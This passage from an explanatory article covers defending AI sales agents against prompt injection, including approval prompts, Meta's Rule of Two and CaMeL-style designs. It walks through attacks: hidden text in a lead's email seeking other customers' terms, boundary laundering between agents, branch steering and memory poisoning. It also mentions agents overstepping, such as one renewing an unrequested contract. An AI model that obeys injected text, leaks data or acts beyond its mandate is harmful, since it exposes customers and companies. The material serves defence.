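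The same study gives some support to the second explanation. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently stopped approving each step and instead watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong.

These rates may not apply to sales. A programmer can usually run tests and restore an earlier version of a file, so it is reasonable to let the agent continue and correct it later. A salesperson who interrupts the agent after it sends a bad email is too late to stop the email. She may also read more carefully than a programmer does, because the message has her name on it and she knows the customer.

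Older research on browser warnings suggests that the design of a prompt matters a good deal. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser couldn't verify a site's security certificate, users continued past the warning 70% of the time in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. The two groups of users may have differed, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the common claim that people ignore warnings.

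### Reviewing 200 follow-ups a day

Suppose a sales team's agent writes 200 follow-up emails a day and one representative approves each of them. At 20 seconds per email, the review takes her about 67 minutes. Writing the emails by hand would take ten hours at three minutes each, so the agent still saves the team nearly nine hours.

But 20 seconds isn't long. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, it covers 80 words:

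| Time per email | Time per day | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17 minutes | The recipient and the subject line |
| 20 seconds | 67 minutes | About 80 words of text |
| 60 seconds | 200 minutes | A short email, and a quick look at the deal in HubSpot |

Only the approach in the last row gives her much chance of finding a price taken from an expired quote, and it takes more than three hours a day.

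She also has to stay alert through long stretches without a mistake. If 1% of the drafts contain a serious mistake, she will see about two a day. If a better agent reduces this to 0.1%, she will spend around five and a half hours reading 1,000 emails over a five-day week to find about one bad one. Before the week ends, she may well start approving emails without reading them. The better agent probably still sends fewer bad emails overall, but her review adds less protection.

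### The case for fewer prompts

Speed is the obvious reason to remove approval prompts. A lead who writes at nine in the evening may get an answer from a competitor before anyone approves the agent's reply. Requiring approval also rules out some unattended work. Google's guide covers programs that an administrator authorises to act as employees. When nobody is there to answer an approval form, these programs can take only actions that don't need one.

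An approval prompt that nobody reads can be worse than no prompt. It doesn't stop a harmful email, but the company may believe it is protected and neglect other safeguards. It also shifts the blame to the employee who clicked "approve", even if that employee had to answer more than a hundred prompts that day.

Nobody can take back a sent email, so a check afterwards comes too late. Automated checks can't yet fully replace human approval. Anthropic reported that the one in Claude Code missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Engadget suggests starting with approval and loosening it once the user is comfortable with the quality and tone of Claude's replies. Those replies are reasonable evidence of how the agent handles ordinary writing, but even a month of good ones is little evidence of how it will respond to a hostile message.

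Both arguments support removing approval prompts for actions that are easy to reverse. Claude's default settings require approval both to create a label and to send a reply. A team could let Claude create labels without approval but still require it for sending, so that people see fewer prompts and more of them concern actions that are hard to reverse.

The team could also review only some of the emails. Suppose 30 of the 200 follow-ups contain a price, have an attachment or go to an address the company has never written to. Reviewing those for a full minute each takes half an hour, less than half the time needed to review all 200 for 20 seconds each. The other 170 go out unread, and one of them could still describe a customer's confidential plans. Ordinary software rather than the model would have to pick out the 30, because a hijacked model could classify its own email as routine.

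## How can the system limit what a hijacked agent can do?

A business can limit a hijacked agent by having ordinary software, rather than the model, decide which records the agent can read and where it can send them. The most thorough published design of this kind, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, keeps a hostile email from adding steps to an agent's work, but agents using it complete fewer ordinary tasks. HubSpot's and Manus's connector documentation describes no such design. A sales team can still get part of the benefit from account settings and splitting the work between separate tasks.

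### Preventing obedience and limiting damage

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several defenses meant to keep a model from obeying hostile text. Developers can train the model to resist instructions in tool results, or have a second model filter suspected instructions out of an email before the agent reads it. They can also repeat the user's request after the email (prompt sandwiching) or mark the email's text so that the model can tell where it came from (spotlighting).

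All of these rely on learned behaviour, so an attacker who keeps trying may find a wording that works. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reproduces the attack success rates from *The Attacker Moves Second* for each defence. These are five of them:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Automated attacks that adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changes to the prompt | 28% | 99% |
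| Prompt sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | 21% | 95% |
| SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Google's Model Armor | Filter | 0% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |

Newer models resist adaptive attacks better, so training is worth having, but a company can't treat it as a guarantee.

Other defences limit the damage when the model obeys an attacker's instructions. If the agent's HubSpot user doesn't have permission to open another team's deals, HubSpot refuses the request however persuasive the attacker's email was, because the permission check doesn't depend on the email. The attacker has to find a mistake in the rule or a route that nobody restricted, as Zenity did with Salesforce's Trusted URLs.

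OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests comparing agents by their "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. For an agent that replies to customers, requiring approval before it sends a reply lowers this maximum but doesn't stop leaks by other routes.

A limit can also be too coarse. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices tries to renew a software subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract.

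Tighter limits make an agent less versatile. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who accept this trade-off. Their designs deliberately keep an agent from solving "arbitrary tasks".

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to choose which abilities to give up. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

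- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a CRM record, so the rule covers more than Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check on them. Starting a new session gives the agent an empty context.

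A sales agent that reads leads, queries the CRM and sends mail has all three. If the company removes one, it gets a rather different product:

| What the agent gives up | What it can still do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text | Write renewal reminders from dates and stages that staff entered | A field it reads may contain a lead's words after all |
| The CRM and private mail | Answer new enquiries from public product pages | It sends a false promise from the company's address |
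| Sending and changing records | Read a lead, look up the company and draft a reply | The draft misleads the representative |

Keeping strangers' text away from the agent is hard because HubSpot stores what leads type into forms and write in emails. The company would have to restrict the agent to fields that only its staff or software fill in. If the company blocks the agent from sending messages, it must also block web browsing and automatic image loading, since both can leak data.

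Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without it can act only on systems that don't matter. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

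Ayzenberg's answer works for an agent confined to a test environment, but less well for one that replies to leads from the company's own address. Even if that agent has no private data, the company can be liable for what the agent tells a customer, as Air Canada found.

The limit of two properties per session leaves another gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes attacks in which an untrusted source writes something that a later session retrieves and trusts. A CRM can act as this memory. For example, an agent might read a hostile lead on Monday and save a note about it. On Tuesday another agent, which may send email but not read leads, might find the note and treat it as the company's own. Each session stays within the limit, but the attack works across the two. To prevent this, the company has to treat anything an agent writes after reading a stranger's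 text as untrusted too.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), lets one agent keep all three properties but stops outside text from choosing its actions. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it builds on his 2023 proposal to keep outside text away from the language model that uses tools and have a second model, which has no tools, read it instead.

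For example, a representative might ask the agent to find Priya's email address in her last message and send her the price list:

1. A planning model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but not Priya's message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the message, extracts an address, fetches the price list and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the message and stores it without showing the text to the planning model.
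3. The interpreter gives the message to the reading model and asks for an email address. The reading model can return an address, but it can't call a tool.
4. The interpreter labels the address. These labels, which the researchers call capabilities, record where a piece of data came from and who may read it. The message came from outside, so the address extracted from it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter applies a policy, which is a rule written in code. The policy might allow known addresses and ask the representative about any other.

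A hostile message can't add a step, because the planning model finishes the program before any model reads the message. But in Willison's original design, the message could still make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the system would then send the price list there. The DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw and added the labels and policies to fix it.

Checking each tool call also matters when a company runs its agents in a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits any outgoing mail, an injected instruction can make the agent send data out in a plausible email.

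### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the standard test described earlier. Researchers who retested CaMeL in 2026 found that it protected agents very well but often made them much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, though, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

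An agent that stops early is hard to exploit. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL was secure but the result was unusable. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before it stopped. All these runs used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which often failed to write a complete program, so the unusable results may be due more to the model than to CaMeL's design.

Stronger models seem to lose less of their ability to complete tasks when they run CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. When every agent ran CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

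Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but the older models accounted for most of that improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On these attacks alone, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would reduce the number of tasks completed without improving security. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore to protect against attackers who adapt, and this test didn't include any. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from the test that GPT-5.5 is immune.

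One drawback of CaMeL is that its planning model can't see the data when it writes the plan. An ordinary agent can find the amount by reading a HubSpot record, but CaMeL's planning model must be told in advance where the amount is. Developers can solve this problem by describing exactly what each tool returns.

A task is harder to plan when a message determines the work. If the request is to do whatever Priya asks, it doesn't specify whether she wants a quote, a meeting or a cancellation, so the plan needs a branch for each. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which CaMeL was adapted to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

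Buyers should also be wary of products described as "CaMeL-style", because a simplified version of CaMeL may not protect an agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a version that kept a policy based on the user's request, using agents that run commands on a computer. This version gave no measurable protection overall, though *INFUSE* limits that conclusion to the version tested. It also found that a defence trained into the model did help.

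### When one agent instructs another

A business might assign reading to one agent and sending to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this separation can fail even when every agent runs CaMeL. In their test, one agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator instructed both. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

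The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into the sentence it passed to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request and wrote a two-step plan to message Julie on Slack and email the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent an instruction and a separate set of data. Software refuses any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. No attack succeeded in the 949 test cases for each model. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

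*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the entire plan before it runs. CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so it may block an email only after the agent has spent an hour preparing it. CaMeLoT maps the paths the program could take and tests them against rules that cover the whole sequence. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can repair the plan. The method can reject some safe plans because it allows for more repetitions of a loop than would really occur.

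This could also preserve restrictions that context compaction might drop, such as the one on writing to Acme during a legal dispute. A rule requiring a check for disputes before every bulk mailing would be stored outside the context, so it would apply each time.

### The hostile message from Priya again

The earlier message in Priya's name contained a question about prices for a second office and, in tiny white type, a request for other customers' terms. This time the sales team uses an agent that runs CaMeL. The representative asks the agent to answer Priya's latest message using Acme's deal and the current price list.

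The planning model writes a program that fetches those three things, has the reading model draft a reply, and sends the reply to the address on the message. The attack now goes differently:

| Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the hidden paragraph | The reading model reads it but has no tools |
| The agent searches HubSpot for other customers' deals | The program contains no such search, and the message can't add one |
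| The agent includes the other customers' terms in its reply | The reading model has only Acme's deal and the price list, though it could invent figures |
| The agent sends the reply to the attacker | The address doesn't match Priya's in HubSpot, so the policy holds the email and asks the representative |

Other customers' terms are safe because the program never searches for them. The policy check before sending protects Acme's terms, which would otherwise have gone to an impostor. If the attacker had broken into Priya's real mailbox, the address would match and the attacker would receive Acme's terms, but not any other customer's.

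This works because the representative made a narrow request. If she had asked for a price in line with what similar customers pay, the program itself would have fetched their deals, and the reading model could have put them in the reply. Only a policy that forbids sending one customer's terms to another would then stop the leak, and someone has to write and maintain that policy. Willison sees this as a weakness because users find such rules difficult and may start approving everything if the system asks too often.

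### False facts that still get through

CaMeL can't check whether a customer's message is true. Suppose the attacker's hidden paragraph says that Acme's finance director has already agreed a 30% discount with the head of sales. Before a call, the representative asks for a summary of Acme's recent emails. The program fetches them, the reading model includes the supposed agreement in the summary, and the representative offers Acme the discount.

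No policy stops this, because the agent made only the calls in its plan and showed the result only to the person who asked for it. The label still records that the summary came from outside mail. A well-designed product could display the source next to the claim, so she could check with the head of sales before the call.

An attacker can also use false facts to change which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included dismissing cookie notices. A sales program might mark a deal as lost if the customer has cancelled, and otherwise send a renewal. A forged cancellation would make it mark a real deal as lost, even though the attacker added no step to the program. The team could prevent this by having software accept cancellations only from an address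 on file, or by asking a person to confirm them.

### What a sales team can do now

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than it should have, among the risks. OpenAI's August guide for companies deploying agents recommends giving an agent only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task lasts, with an independent check before it changes records or contacts customers.

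The products a sales team already uses support some of this:

| Measure | What it limits | What it costs | Whether it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted CRM user | The records a hijacked agent can read or change | The agent can't answer questions that cross teams | Yes, in HubSpot |
| Dedicated mailbox | Access to old correspondence and password resets | Another account to manage | Yes, in Gmail, and Manus can connect to it |
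| Connectors chosen for each task | The accounts that one hostile text can affect | Someone has to set up each type of task | Yes, in Manus's developer interface |
| Separate agents for reading and sending | Strangers' text reaching an agent that can send | Less flexible replies, and software to build | Partly, because the company must build the handover |
| Approved recipients | Mail to an attacker's address | New leads need an exception | Partly, through Google Workspace's administrator settings |
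| Approved web addresses | Data leaving through web requests | Less research on prospects | Not in Manus's connector documentation |
| Short-lived tokens | How long a stolen token works | Frequent reconnection and less unattended work | Partly, because vendors can renew access |
| Logs | How long misuse goes unnoticed | Storage, privacy risks and staff time | Partly, spread across the products |
| Tested way to revoke access | How long an incident lasts | Staff time for a drill | Yes, in all three |

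A restricted CRM user is probably the best place to start. The company creates a HubSpot user for the agent, gives that user access to only the records the agent needs, and connects Manus through it instead of through an administrator's account. After connecting, the team can run `get_user_details`, which HubSpot recommends for checking the available tools and record types. Having a separate user also makes the agent's changes easier to tell apart from a colleague's.

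The agent's mailbox should receive only sales enquiries, and nobody should use its address to register for other services. A hijacked agent would then find no salary discussions or password reset links there. This mainly limits what an attacker can read, because the agent could still write to customers from the company's domain.

Choosing connectors for each task doesn't fully limit what an agent can do. Manus warns that clearing a task's connectors doesn't remove tools that come from other features, so the agent may still be able to browse the web. If a developer replaces Gmail with HubSpot in a follow-up message, the emails the agent has already read stay in its context. The developer needs to start a new task to separate the two properly. In Manus's developer interface, developers also select whole connectors rather than individual tools, so a task that loads Gmail to read mail may be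 able to send it as well.

A team with a programmer could get around this by splitting the work:

1. An ordinary script with the `gmail.readonly` scope fetches a new message and passes the text to a Manus task that has no connectors.
2. The task fills in a short form with the product, the number of users and a type of request chosen from a fixed list. The script rejects any other answer.
3. The script looks up the sender's address in HubSpot. If it finds a match, it starts a new task with only the HubSpot connector. The instruction consists of fixed wording, the matching record's number and the checked answers.
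4. That task drafts a reply, and a representative reads it and sends it.

If the hostile message in Priya's name went through this system, the task that reads it would have no customer records to search. That task might send the message's text to a website, but the attacker already has that text. The form has no field for a request to include other customers' terms, and the script would find no match for the private address. Adding a free-text field for "other comments" would make the attack possible again, because the attacker's words could become part of the next task's instruction.

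The arrangement also discards useful details. For example, if the real Priya asks to copy in a colleague, the form may have no field for that request. The drafting task can still read hostile text that an earlier lead left in HubSpot, and it may be able to send data out through a web browser. HubSpot's Sensitive Data setting would stop the task from reading past emails and notes, but the setting applies to the whole account.

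Limiting who the agent can email works better for existing customers than for new leads. Gmail's sending scope allows mail to any address. Google Workspace administrators can restrict an account's mail to approved addresses or domains, but a sales team hears from new people every day. A more useful rule would let the agent reply to an unknown address only if the reply contains no data from HubSpot. The company would have to build that check into its own sending software.

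OpenAI advises using short-lived credentials that work for only one task. Customers have little control over this, because a vendor with a refresh token can keep renewing its access. But a company that uses Manus only for a monthly clean-up can disconnect HubSpot after each one. A thief who breaks into Manus between clean-ups should find no working HubSpot token for that company. Disconnecting does not prevent a hijacking during the clean-up.

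OpenAI recommends logging who started a task, which agent ran it, each tool action and its destination, any approvals, and what changed. A sales team would have to assemble this record from Manus's task history, HubSpot's record histories and Gmail's Sent folder. Logging full copies of every email would make investigations easier but would also create another store of customer data to protect.

OpenAI also points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. A token may still work after the task ends, and after someone revokes the token, a task may continue with data it has already read. The team can practise both steps on an invented customer record in HubSpot. Someone starts a long task that reads the record, stops it, removes the connector in Manus and revokes access at HubSpot and Google. They then check that the agent can no longer open the record, and note how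 long the procedure took.
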